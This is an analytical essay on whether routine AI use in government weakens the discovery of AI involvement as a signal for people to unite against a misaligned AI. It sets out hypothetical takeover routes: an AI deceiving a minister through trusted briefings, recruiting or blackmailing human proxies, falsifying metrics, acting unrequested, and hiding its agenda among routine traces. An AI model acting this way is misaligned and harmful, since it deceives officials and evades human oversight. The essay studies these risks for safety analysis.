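# Does routine AI use in government weaken AI involvement as a warning sign?

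## Why AI involvement might serve as a warning sign

One hopeful view is that if an AI system began to seek political power against the wishes of those who built it, people would join forces against it once they discovered its influence on events. On that view, AI involvement looks like a natural warning sign. AI involvement here means any part that an AI system plays in a political or administrative decision, from correcting a text to starting an action. But officials in many countries already ask AI systems for drafts and advice, so discovering that an AI system had shaped a government decision may not alarm anyone.

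### How an AI system might gain power through people

A misaligned AI is a system whose aims differ from those that its developers and users intend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives nearly the same definition for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual work, and connects misalignment with the fear of a takeover in which humanity loses control over its future. A system can be misaligned without anyone intending harm. Suppose a health ministry wants shorter waits for surgery and trains a system on its waiting-time records. If the system ends up aiming to lower the recorded times by any means, it is misaligned.

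Such a system would not have to win by force. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay for his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asked whether AI systems could win if they turned on people, leaving aside why they might. Much of his answer involves human allies. AI systems could recruit people by deceiving or blackmailing them, or by sincerely promising to treat them well afterwards. The recruits could then rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would make the danger hard for the authorities to detect. AI systems might also use threats to make political leaders cooperate, or the heads of companies that run large numbers of AI systems. Karnofsky called these scenarios speculative, and he assumed that many AI systems would coordinate with one another.

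There is now some evidence for the persuasion part of this story. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the result stated in its title, though its discussion of the consequences is mostly about people who use or sell the technology. Influence might become concentrated among the companies, political campaigns and states that already have the most resources. Even if every user had equal access, the suppliers of persuasive AI might also gain influence. None of this shows an AI system persuading people for ends of its own, and ministers also hear from many people outside a chat window. But the finding does weaken one reason for dismissing the political route, that an AI system looking for allies would be less persuasive than the humans it competed with.

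### The expectation that people would unite

Karnofsky considered the objection that people would see warning signs and stop the takeover early. He guessed that some signs would appear but doubted that they would be enough. He pointed out that civil wars and revolutions also give some warning, yet people move quickly from peace to fighting once they see a chance to act together and succeed. In his comparison, the AI systems are the rebels. They avoid isolated, doomed attacks and mostly behave well while their numbers grow. A few incidents of misbehaviour come to light, but people keep using AI.

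A reader who commented on the essay applied the comparison to people, arguing that they too would go from not fighting to fighting if warning signs appeared. Civil wars set competing interests against each other, whereas an AI takeover would be bad for almost everyone, except the few who would welcome the end of the world. People would therefore have an incentive to coordinate that the parties to a civil war lack. This is the plainest form of the united-resistance expectation. The reader did not consider it a strong objection to Karnofsky, because humanity's record of coordinating on global problems is far from flawless.

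The intuition is much older than the essay. In *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?*, forum user Brit recalled President Reagan telling the United Nations in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat. Brit suggested that an unaligned AGI might be that threat, but found the promise of unity perhaps too comforting, since it leaves open what the unity would look like.

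Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, built a game-theoretic model of conflict among people whom AI threatens, prompted by the dispute between those who prioritize AI's current harms and those who prioritize its future harms. They use the model to explain why groups facing a common threat have historically gained by uniting, and why the threat has gained by dividing them. An AI system with human allies would already have begun to divide people. Some of those allies would expect to benefit from its victory, rightly or wrongly, so not everyone would believe that everyone stands to lose. Defending constitutional rights poses a similar difficulty. Weingast (2014), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats it as a coordination problem among citizens, with asymmetries that they find hard to resolve without some central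 direction.

Readers of Karnofsky's essay also disagreed about whether people would notice in time. One argued that a hostile system would be threatened by rival AI systems that humans might build next, so it would first seize the world's powerful computers, and people would see that happen. Another answered that it could take over a single supercomputer and lie dormant until it had an overwhelming advantage, leaving people nothing to notice but an unexplained spike of activity one afternoon. The first reader replied that waiting would leave humans free to build rivals. Whichever reader is right about computers, the political route is harder to spot, because a system that works through advisers and allies may never need to seize anything conspicuous.

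A common interest in stopping the AI is not enough by itself. People also have to learn that the AI is involved and see that it is working against them, and each person needs some reason to believe that enough others will act while the AI can still be stopped.

### Bright lines and focal points

A bright line is a boundary clear enough that everyone can see when someone crosses it and expects others to react. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why only some boundaries have this property. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) studied people who need to act alike but cannot talk to one another. For example, a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store each have to guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is guessing too. They may both think of the lost-and-found office, but this only helps if the store has just one. Such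 a solution is called a focal point, an option people converge on because each expects the others to choose it. A focal point has to be prominent and, ideally, unique.

Schelling tried such puzzles on small, informal samples. In one, two commanders had to choose, without communicating, the line on a map that their troops would occupy, and the troops would clash if the lines did not match. Most respondents drew the line along the river, while the fifteen who ignored the river drew fourteen different lines. Another puzzle asked two people with incomes of $100 and $150 to share a $25 tax without conferring, and most split it in proportion to income, paying $10 and $15. When Schelling added family sizes and spending habits to the same question, most respondents fell back on an even split because the extra facts obscured the difference in incomes. He added that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious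 outcome can obscure it deliberately by multiplying definitions and adding noise.

Schelling concluded that unspoken agreements in warfare need terms that differ in kind from the alternatives. The armies of the Second World War had a largely tacit agreement not to use poison gas, and he doubted that they could have settled on anything more permissive. "Some gas" raises questions about how much, where and under what circumstances, while "no gas" is simple. By the same reasoning, "no AI in government decisions" could serve as a bright line in a way that "AI where appropriate" could not.

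In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), Schelling applied the idea to nuclear weapons. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could make nuclear weapons with a smaller yield than the largest conventional bombs, so it was convention, not destructive power alone, that led people to keep treating all nuclear weapons as different. Schelling also thought that such thresholds can often be undermined. Someone who dislikes a threshold may try to erode it when little depends on it, so that it will not be in the way later. He recalled proposals to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions. The decisive argument against them was that they would accustom the world to nuclear explosions and so weaken the inhibition against using nuclear weapons. The memory of Hiroshima and, by the time of the lecture, sixty years of non-use supported that taboo. Governments have no comparable history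 of abstaining from AI, so a threshold for its use is much easier to erode.

### Evidence and signal

Crossing a bright line can be evidence that something is wrong. It can also be a signal that people use to coordinate, regardless of its value as evidence. These two functions are easy to confuse.

The strength of a warning sign as evidence depends on its base rate, meaning how often it appears when nothing is wrong. Suppose a government makes 10,000 decisions a year, and a misaligned AI has steered 10 of them, leaving traces of AI in all 10. If such traces also appear in 1 in 100 of the other decisions, an investigator who checks everything will find about 110 decisions with traces, including the 10 that were steered. A decision with traces then has about a 1 in 11 chance of having been steered, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a decision picked at random, so the investigator would be right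 to follow up every trace even though most are innocent. In general, finding a trace multiplies the odds that a decision was steered by the frequency of traces among steered decisions divided by their frequency among ordinary ones, which here is 1 divided by 0.01, or 100.

Schelling observed that where a regime can easily remove the leaders of a revolt, people can coordinate only if they have a signal so clear that everyone can be sure everyone else reads it the same way, because there is safety in numbers. This is why riots often start from an "incident", which coordinates people in place of a leader whom the authorities would have arrested. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2006) models citizens who can unseat a ruler only if enough of them rebel, and who each observe some private sign of how well the government is performing, such as their own welfare. With only these private signs,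 citizens struggle to act together even when many of them have seen signs of misrule. When the signs are noisy, the model also produces some inefficient rebellions. A public ready to rise at any trace of AI would similarly have to accept some false alarms.

A signal can prompt people to act even when it is weak evidence. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with fire alarms. It describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups of three neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those who sat with two actors feigning indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argued that people fear looking foolish and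 take their cue from others who are also trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but it lets everyone know that everyone else also knows of a possible fire. Grace (2021), in an article examining the claim, described the alarm as making it socially acceptable to act on that possibility.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that smoke is public too, and that people respond to alarms because schools have drilled them to do so since childhood. The objection has some force, and it matters for politics because nobody has rehearsed how to respond when an AI system contributes to a decision. Officials who refuse an order also risk their careers, whereas the strangers in the experiment risked only a little embarrassment. For officials, a clear public rule may be a better model than an alarm. Dragu and Polborn (2021) argue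 that human rights laws, if they are common knowledge, coordinate what administrators expect of each other when a government asks them to carry out policies that violate rights. An administrator who knows that colleagues recognise the same limit has less reason to fear refusing alone. A rule that barred AI systems from certain decisions could plausibly work in the same way if all the officials involved knew it.

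A sign can therefore work well as evidence but poorly as a prompt for public action, or the reverse. If an analyst found a faint statistical tilt in a year of AI-written advice, it might be strong evidence of manipulation, but nobody would protest over it. Everyone would easily understand a leaked log showing that a chatbot wrote the prime minister's speech, but the log would prove almost nothing.

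### A ladder of AI involvement

Whether AI involvement could serve either purpose depends on how much the AI system did. The table lists five degrees of involvement, with invented examples from one transport ministry considering closing a rural railway line.

| Rung | Example |
|---|---|
| Editing a text | An official writes a memo in favour of closing the line, and an AI system corrects the grammar. |
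| Drafting a text | The official lists the reasons for closure, and the system writes the memo. |
| Advising on a choice | The official asks which of twelve lines to close. The system compares costs and passenger numbers and recommends one, and the minister decides. |
| Making the choice | The ministry lets the system select the line, and staff carry out the closure without reviewing it. |
| Starting an action nobody requested | The system, which has access to the ministry's email so that it can arrange meetings, writes to a contractor and cancels the track repairs. |

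The first three examples are routine use, in which a person asks AI for help with a task they are responsible for. Letting the system select the line is a harder case because the ministry asked for the selection, but it is no longer obvious who is responsible for it. Cancelling the repairs is not routine use. An AI agent, which is a system that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, might do something like this, and some agents did act without authorization in 2026.

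By Schelling's standard, the candidates for a bright line are at the two ends of the ladder. "No AI at all" is as simple as "no gas", and "no unrequested action" also marks a difference in kind. The boundary between advising and choosing blurs once a minister signs whatever the system recommends, even though formally the minister either signs or does not. There is hardly any boundary between light editing and full drafting.

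The ladder measures how much an AI system does, not whose aims it serves. Even a system on a low rung could have an autonomous AI agenda, in which it steers decisions toward aims that no responsible person gave it. For example, an editing tool that softened every criticism of one rail contractor across many memos could do the ministry more harm than an agent that cancelled a duplicate room booking without asking.

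## The case that routine use removes the warning

An editing tool that favours one rail contractor leaves the same traces as a tool that only corrects grammar. The argument that routine use removes the warning starts from this resemblance. Different authors supply different parts of it, and in its strongest form it has five premises:

1. A misaligned AI seeking political power would do much of its work through tasks that officials already give to AI systems, such as summarizing reports, advising on choices and drafting texts.
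2. Officials, parties and agencies give AI systems these tasks so often that traces of AI turn up in many decisions where nothing is wrong.
3. A trace of AI in a decision is therefore weak evidence that an AI system steered it toward aims of its own.
4. People who see such traces every day, and leave them in their own work, do not expect one another to react to a new one.
5. People act together against a threat only if they have reason to believe in it and expect enough others to join them.

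*Conclusion:* discovering AI involvement in a decision will not, by itself, unite people against a misaligned AI.

On this argument, people might still fight an AI system once they knew it was working against them. But where AI use is routine, discovering it would not show them this, or give them any reason to expect others to join them.

The argument depends on a second, factual premise, that government use of AI is already routine. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes AI as already pervading many aspects of democratic government, largely without the public's notice or consent. If that is right, people who find AI involved in a decision may be noticing something that has been ordinary for years.

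The first premise needs more defence, since it is not obvious why an AI system with aims of its own would write memos. One answer is that it would gain influence by being useful. Suppose a finance minister has consulted the same system for two years and has done well whenever she followed its advice. It then falsely reports that the national statistics office is overstating inflation. The report looks just like the hundred true ones before it. Two officials confirm it, but both relied on summaries from the same system, and when she asks for the opposing case, the system gives her a weak one. To mislead her, the system needs only a good record and control over what she reads, not extraordinary eloquence.

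A sceptic can reply that human advisers are biased too, since specialists often exaggerate the threats in their own field, and that democracies have coped. This comparison is reassuring as long as ministers can follow an AI system's arguments unaided, or have a second, independent system to check the first. These conditions matter because a human adviser usually reaches only a few decision-makers, who can consult rival advisers and weigh the matter for themselves, whereas one AI system might advise a whole cabinet and also summarize the rivals' objections.

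### Dilution of evidence

An example with invented numbers shows how routine use weakens the evidence. Suppose an AI pursuing its own agenda secretly steers 1 in every 1,000 decisions, and 90% of the steered decisions carry traces of AI. Out of 100,000 decisions, 100 are steered and 90 of those carry traces. How strongly a trace suggests steering then depends on how many of the other 99,900 decisions also carry one.

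| Share of innocent decisions with traces | Innocent decisions with traces | Steered decisions with traces | Chance that a trace marks a steered decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 90 | about 8% |
| 60% | 59,940 | 90 | about 0.15% |
| 90% | 89,910 | 90 | 0.1% |

When 1% of innocent decisions carry traces, a trace is well worth following up, as in the earlier example. At 60%, finding one barely raises the probability of a hidden agenda above the original 0.1%. At 90%, a trace carries no information. Only the way honest officials work differs between the three rows, since hidden agendas are equally common in each and leave the same number of traces.

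Checking the traces also takes far more work in the second case. At one day per file, an investigator would need between four and five working years to check every trace in the first case and about 240 in the second, and would find the same 90 decisions in both. A file without traces is also less reassuring in the second case, because the chance that there is a hidden agenda behind it rises from about 0.01% to 0.025%.

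Government does not necessarily become safer as AI use spreads. Agendas might become more common too, because more systems would have access to more decisions. But they would have to become much more common for a trace to be as strong a warning as before. If traces appeared in 60% of innocent decisions, agendas would have to lie behind roughly 1 decision in 18 for a trace to point to an agenda 8% of the time again.

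Traces of AI use also enter government from outside. US agencies invite public comments on the rules they propose, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that outside groups could use AI to influence or capture an agency. It suggests using watermarks, or tests for AI-written text, to give different kinds of comments different weight. It would not exclude AI-assisted comments entirely, for reasons of fairness and accessibility. Someone who struggles to write formal English may have a good point but need a chatbot to express it. A fair agency therefore has to keep accepting comments with innocent traces of AI use, even if it can detect every trace.

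The calculation treats all traces of AI alike. A narrower sign, such as a run of memos that all favour one contractor, might still have a low base rate.

### Loss of coordination

The weakness of the evidence would matter less if people still treated AI involvement as a signal to act together, but routine use also undermines that. An official who finds a chatbot's phrasing in a ministerial order has probably seen colleagues find the same thing before and show no concern. So even if this order worries her, she has no reason to think her colleagues are worried too.

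Officials who might overstep their limits also notice when AI use stops drawing objections. In Weingast's model, limits on officials last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that officials have their own interest in respecting them. A minister who expects an outcry over an AI-written order has a reason to write it himself. He loses that reason once he expects no outcry, and other ministers learn to expect none each time such an order passes without comment.

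Research on democratic backsliding, the gradual erosion of democracy under elected governments, shows in more detail how people fail to unite. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) describes defenders of democracy who cannot agree on whether they face a threat to the system or merely policies they dislike. Cautioners want more evidence before they go beyond ordinary opposition. Alarmists see an imminent danger and favour extraordinary measures, such as general strikes. Strategic alarmists share the alarmists' fear but mostly stay within normal politics, partly because they doubt that the public would follow them. Officials could easily split in the same way if they discovered that an AI system had shaped a series of government orders. Some would call it a drafting aid, some would call it the start of a takeover, and others would privately fear a takeover but publicly ask for a review.

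*Takeover Not Required*, an essay in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series that presents the views of its individual authors, describes a scenario in which researchers discover that humanity can avert a catastrophe by turning off the internet for three days. The essay presents the shutdown as physically possible but unlikely, because no authority is trusted enough across parties and countries to create a shared belief in the threat. It compares this to 1931, when the US government briefly considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison after his death. Critics warned of lost productivity and danger to life, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

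The Edison story is weak evidence about emergencies, as the essay partly concedes, because a tribute protects nobody. Divided groups also sometimes unite. Somer and McCoy describe US Democrats who split over forcing a government shutdown in early 2025 but quickly agreed to threaten one in January 2026, after immigration officers had killed two citizens in Minneapolis. Venezuela's opposition parties also united and won a large legislative majority in 2015, but only about fifteen years after the backsliding began. A shocking event or a long accumulation of harm can restore coordination. But routine AI involvement is not shocking, and if a misaligned AI were gaining power, its opponents might not have fifteen years to unite.

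### Complicity

Officials who use AI are badly placed to denounce others for using it. Suppose an opposition leader reveals that a chatbot drafted an emergency order. If the leader's own speeches were drafted with AI, the minister can deflect the criticism by pointing that out. Somer and McCoy point out that opposition parties already have a credibility problem when they warn about threats to democracy, because they are competing for power and citizens may suspect them of self-interest. A party that relied on AI in its own campaign would give citizens another reason for suspicion.

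People can dismiss even a sincere warning about AI when the person giving it also promotes its use in government. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at a Federal Reserve event in July 2025 that he feared a future in which people rely on AI systems they cannot understand and society veers off in a strange direction without anyone meaning harm. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a US think tank, replied in a commentary for The Washington Times (2025) that Altman was bringing this future closer. OpenAI had just offered ChatGPT Enterprise to US federal agencies for $1 for the coming year. Kendal took the danger seriously, but a listener who wanted to dismiss Altman's warning could use the $1 offer as an excuse.

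*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that AI systems could come to resemble the powerful ministers of imperial China, and it retells an old story about how complicity can silence a court. Zhao Gao, a Qin dynasty chancellor who was planning a revolt, presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials kept silent, some agreed, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had the last group prosecuted. In Niu's reading, the test showed everyone at once the penalty for telling the truth, and it left the officials who had agreed unable to expose the lie without admitting their part in it.

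Officials in a modern ministry face far milder pressure, because nobody threatens them for declining to use a chatbot. Politicians also accuse one another of things they do themselves, often without much embarrassment. Complicity probably makes warnings easier to deflect more often than it prevents them. The argument from complicity rests on reasoning about incentives, without any record of officials who stayed silent because they used AI themselves.

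### Small steps

A ministry can hand over its rail policy to an AI system gradually, with no particular day on which the handover happens. In the first year the system corrects the ministry's memos, and in the second it writes them. By the fourth it is choosing which railway lines to close, because the minister has accepted every recommendation for eighteen months and nobody has time to check.

Scholars of democratic backsliding describe the same difficulty with human leaders. An article from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict and cooperation, compares the process to taking small bites, each preparing the next. Haggard's *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* draws on sixteen cases and lists the fact that abuses come gradually as one of three causes, because this divides and disorients oppositions.

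In Turkey's 2010 referendum, Somer and McCoy recount, the government put 26 constitutional amendments to the vote as a single package. Most were uncontroversial reforms, such as collective bargaining for civil servants, but several made it possible to pack the courts with loyalists. Many voters who wanted the reforms judged each amendment separately, decided that the good outweighed the bad, and voted for the package under the motto "Insufficient but Yes". Opponents saw the same amendments as part of a pattern. A government could bundle AI tools in much the same way, combining twenty that everyone wants with one that decides which complaints reach the minister.

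Of the 25 countries that Somer and McCoy count as having backslid since 1990, only four have recovered their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has kept it for more than five years. Backsliding is therefore hard to reverse, but these figures don't establish that small steps are the reason, since backsliding leaders also control legislatures and benefit from polarization.

With AI, the steps can add up without any leader planning them. The MIRI essay gives competition as one reason. It imagines two investment firms with equally good trading systems, one that studies each recommendation before acting and one that simply follows them all. Once such systems reliably beat human traders, the second firm earns far more because it makes many more trades. The essay also explains why steps are hard to reverse. If a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200,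 removing the system no longer looks like a return to normal, because 100 more people would die each week. According to the essay, no clear line separates current AI from a superintelligence, a system that far surpasses humans in every intellectual capacity. People would therefore have no obvious moment to stop, and they would lose more by stopping the longer they waited. This isn't a universal rule, since organizations do abandon software that fails them, but a misaligned AI with any sense would take care to perform well.

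### Human cover

In most governments a person still signs the decision. People treat the signer as the one who decided, so AI involvement looks like clerical help, whatever the system contributed.

Niu finds a precedent in the Ming dynasty. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister to take all executive power himself, which left him with more paperwork than one man could handle. A new body of secretaries began to read the incoming documents and attach a proposed reply to each on a slip of paper. Only the emperor could approve or rewrite these replies, using a vermilion brush. The drafts in effect became the decisions, because approving one took a brushstroke while rejecting it meant working through the whole problem from scratch.

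Niu argues that officials who receive fluent AI drafts face the same choice, with an added professional risk. An official who overrides the system and makes a mistake takes the full blame for ignoring it, while one who follows the system into a mistake can point to its good record or its complexity. Signing is therefore safer even for an official who has doubts. If outsiders discover a mistake, they mostly blame the person who signed. Niu borrows the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for such a person, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

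The US court case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) gives some idea of how people react when a person signs work that an AI helped produce. A lawyer filed a brief that cited precedents ChatGPT had invented. Niu notes that most public discussion treated the episode as one lawyer's incompetence or lapse of ethics. That was a reasonable response to an ordinary software error, but a falsehood planted by a misaligned AI would look much the same at first, and the public might again blame the lawyer and move on.

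Niu also compared data from many countries between 2016 and 2024. States with more administrative capacity and more digital administration had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, even after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu interprets this to mean that capable administrations absorb failures internally, before the public sees them. But these administrations may just have fewer failures, and counts of public incidents cannot separate the two explanations. Niu presents the analysis as a check on whether the idea is plausible, and it can support little more than that.

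### Which mechanisms need a misaligned AI

In 2025, Altman described a drift in which AI models "kind of accidentally take over the world" without ever waking up, and he listed it separately from a rogue AI takeover. He asked what would happen if the president of the United States could do no better than follow ChatGPT's recommendation. Following it might be the right choice each time, but society would still have handed over much of its decision-making. Kendal thought this might already be happening, and cited the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, who had said that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion. Kendal also predicted that AI's influence on public policy could become "nearly indistinguishable".

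Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that states and economies have served people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work, and that this dependence would fade as AI systems replaced workers. Their chapter on states describes politicians who nominally decide while AI systems advise them and draft and interpret the laws. A state that raised most of its revenue by taxing AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. This scenario does not require any AI system to plan a seizure of power. The blogger thezvi writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the AI systems also need not be misaligned, disobey instructions, revolt or collude.

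Most of the case against the warning sign doesn't depend on these things either. Loss of coordination, complicity, small steps and human cover all come from how people behave, and would operate even if every AI system in government had exactly the aims its developers intended. Dilution also comes from honest use, although it only hides something if there is an agenda to hide. But the false report about the statistics office requires either a misaligned AI that aims to deceive the minister or a person who has secretly trained the system to mislead her.

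A misaligned AI could still take advantage of all five mechanisms. Schelling's negotiator obscured an unwelcome outcome by adding noise, and an AI system could do the same by encouraging officials to use it for everything. It would not have to break any rule, since a well-behaved assistant would also offer to help with more tasks.

The hope that people would unite also depends on there being an adversary to unite against. If no AI system is misaligned, there may not be one, because gradual disempowerment could happen through many useful systems doing what their users ask. thezvi argues that stopping this kind of deployment would be far harder than pausing the development of more capable AI, because countries, firms and individuals are competing, and any that hold back lose ground to the rest.

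## The case that an AI with its own agenda would still stand out

Someone who expects people to unite against a misaligned AI can accept most of the argument from routine use and still reject its conclusion. They can grant that AI-written memos may well alarm nobody, but reply that people would still object to an unauthorized actor with its own aims, however familiar the tool is. Most large firms employ bookkeepers, for example, and still don't excuse embezzlement.

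The argument from routine use is about an official learning that an AI system wrote an order, while the reply is about her learning that the system did something nobody asked for or lied to the minister who relied on it. The reply therefore works only if an AI with its own agenda leaves signs that ordinary assistance does not. Four considerations support the reply, and they come from people who were mostly arguing about other questions.

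### A person who asked

When a government uses AI routinely, someone requests the work and someone answers for the result. If a journalist asks why a transport ministry's memo recommends closing a railway line, an official can reply that he asked for the memo, read it and agreed with it. If an AI agent cancels track repairs without being asked, no official can give that answer. The journalist can check whether anyone made a request, whatever her opinion of AI in general.

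Some legislators have treated AI acting without a user's request as a danger sign. New York's RAISE Act covers developers of the most powerful AI models. Under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" was a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm (Gluck, 2025, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

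The final law is narrower. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, it takes effect in January 2027 and counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law covers models that deceive their developers only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The agent that cancelled the track repairs would probably fall outside the law unless someone got hurt. A federal bill from July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), lists loss of control without requiring any harm, so legislators have not settled on one boundary. New York's amendment also brought its definitions closer to California's, so the change may not reflect a judgement that unrequested actions are harmless. All three texts govern what developers must report to the authorities, which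 is a poor guide to what the public would tolerate.

Requests also become a weaker safeguard as agents take on longer work, because one request can set off hundreds of actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, examined actions that its customers' agents took with software tools. People had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of those on complex tasks. Anthropic cannot see whether customers review the work afterwards, so the true figures may be higher.

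An AI can also hide its agenda in work that someone requested. The finance minister who received a false report about the statistics office had asked for a briefing, and she would have been accountable for any decision based on it. A misaligned AI that misled people only when they consulted it would never take an unrequested action.

### Politicians who see the results

Voters and politicians might react to an AI system's effects even if they never discover its part in the decision. A forum reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* granted that the inner workings of a state's AI systems might become a black box, but argued that politicians would still see the consequences and could change a system whose results were obviously bad. The reader asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people were starving while the state built gold statues to AI gods.

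One of the paper's authors replied that politicians already leave some harmful systems in place because incentives within parties, between parties and between states work against changing them. Relying on a system being "obviously bad" might therefore give too little protection. Another participant compared this to climate change, on which they thought governments had done too little despite detailed scientific warnings.

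The reader's argument also assumes that developers can easily stop their AI systems from lying outrageously or tampering with measurements. The reader was not very confident of this, and put the chance of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works toward its own aims while appearing cooperative, at perhaps 20% for systems able to replace human workers. The assumption matters more here than it did in the original exchange, because it fails when a misaligned AI is seeking political power. The health ministry's misaligned system, for example, would report excellent waiting times to the minister even if the real ones were poor.

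Patients would still know how long they had waited, and some would write to their representatives. Politicians are therefore most likely to notice an agenda when they hear about its effects through channels the AI system does not control, and the effects hurt people who can complain. A system that slowly shifted contracts toward one supplier, without doing anyone much harm, could go unnoticed for years.

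### Rivals and adaptation

Politics is full of people with a motive to expose one another. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post, recounts an argument between its author and a friend who held that the market for power is mostly efficient. On this view, rivals would quickly close off any easy route to power, just as traders in an efficient financial market quickly compete away any easy profit. The friend also argued that a hacker can take over a computer suddenly, whereas people adapt to new tricks, and society pushes back against strange events even when they are unexplained.

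If an opposition party found that an AI system had been slanting a minister's briefings, it would have a strong reason to publish the evidence. This partly answers the argument from complicity, because a party that uses chatbots can attack a system for deceiving the minister without condemning its own use of them. A reader of Karnofsky's essay saw no reason for AI systems with different aims to cooperate against humanity, and expected them to compete for the limited number of people able to help them. A system that lost might also have reason to reveal what the winner was doing.

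The post's author was unconvinced, because Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte all took over countries despite the market for power. An AI system could do the same by helping a human proxy. More realistically, it would back several proxies and concentrate on those who made progress. Lenin failed for years before war gave him an opportunity, and an AI system could wait too. The author conceded that most people with such ambitions fail, and did not expect an AI to take power this way, because one far more capable than humans would probably have quicker routes.

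According to the post, Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Their opponents had plenty of warning and still failed to stop them, which suggests that an agenda can stand out without uniting people against it. Dictators had followers who shared their aims, and it is less clear how many people would knowingly follow an AI system. But if the system worked through a proxy, its followers might think they were supporting an ordinary politician.

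Rivals also have a motive to allege manipulation falsely. If every party accused its opponents of taking orders from an AI, voters would have good reason to ignore the accusation even when it was true.

### Experienced users

Routine use might even improve people's judgement. An official who has read a thousand AI-written briefings knows how they usually treat evidence and which questions they leave open, so she may notice an odd briefing sooner than a newcomer would.

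Anthropic's data give this idea some support. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, users with around ten sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, a turn being one stretch of work before the agent stops. More experienced users did so in around 9%, but they also more often let the agent run without approving individual actions. New users did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the rise in interruptions as small.

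The reasons for interrupting are less encouraging, because doubt about the agent's aims is not among the common ones. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and some users had enough help to continue alone. The absence of doubt may only mean that there was nothing to doubt, and the breakdown is open to question because Claude itself sorted the interruptions into categories.

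Programmers can also run the code to see whether it works, while a minister may wait years to learn whether a recommendation on inflation was sound, and may never learn what would have happened otherwise. Experience helps most when a system's behaviour changes. If a ministry's system had favoured one rail contractor from its first day, staff would have no earlier, fairer memos for comparison and might come to regard the preference as normal.

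### Visible and rare

An unrequested action still looks like a better warning sign than a trace of AI use. Suppose again that an AI with its own agenda steers 100 decisions out of 100,000, and that an unrequested action comes to light in 50% of the steered decisions and 0.1% of the innocent ones. That gives 50 steered decisions and about 100 innocent ones, so a decision with a known unrequested action has about a 33% chance of having been steered. For a decision with a trace of AI use, the chance is about 0.15% once 60% of innocent decisions carry such a trace.

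The table varies the two invented rates.

| Rate in steered and innocent decisions | Steered decisions with a known unrequested action | Innocent decisions with one | Chance that the action marks an agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 0.1% | 50 | about 100 | about 33% |
| 50% and 5% | 50 | 4,995 | about 1% |
| 5% and 0.1% | 5 | about 100 | about 5% |

Faulty agents could produce the second row. If AI agents often cancel the wrong meeting or email the wrong contractor by mistake, the innocent rate rises to 5% even though hidden agendas are no more common. At one day per file, an investigator would need about seven months to check every unrequested action in the first row and about twenty years in the second. A 1% chance is still ten times the starting probability, so a patient investigator has reason to continue. But members of the public who have seen ninety-nine such incidents turn out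 to be software faults have little reason to expect a crowd to gather over the hundredth.

In the third row, the AI system conceals what it does or mostly keeps to what people ask of it, so investigators find 5 of the 100 agendas instead of 50. Even in the first row, half the agendas produce no visible unrequested action. Finding no such action in a decision therefore only halves the probability that the AI steered it, from 0.1% to 0.05%.

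The reply therefore holds only if unrequested actions are both visible and rare. Rarity depends mostly on how reliable AI agents are in ordinary use, since each fault that engineers fix makes the remaining incidents more informative. Several agents acted without authorization in 2026, so neither condition is guaranteed.

### The spy in the chancellor's office

Security specialists already compare AI systems with disloyal staff. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the archetypal insider as a spy who works for years inside a sensitive government organisation on behalf of a hostile intelligence agency. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that the risk from misaligned models inside US agencies can be functionally indistinguishable from the risk that human personnel pose. It cites a definition of insider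 risk that covers anyone who uses authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly, to harm national security. That definition includes harm done through entirely routine access.

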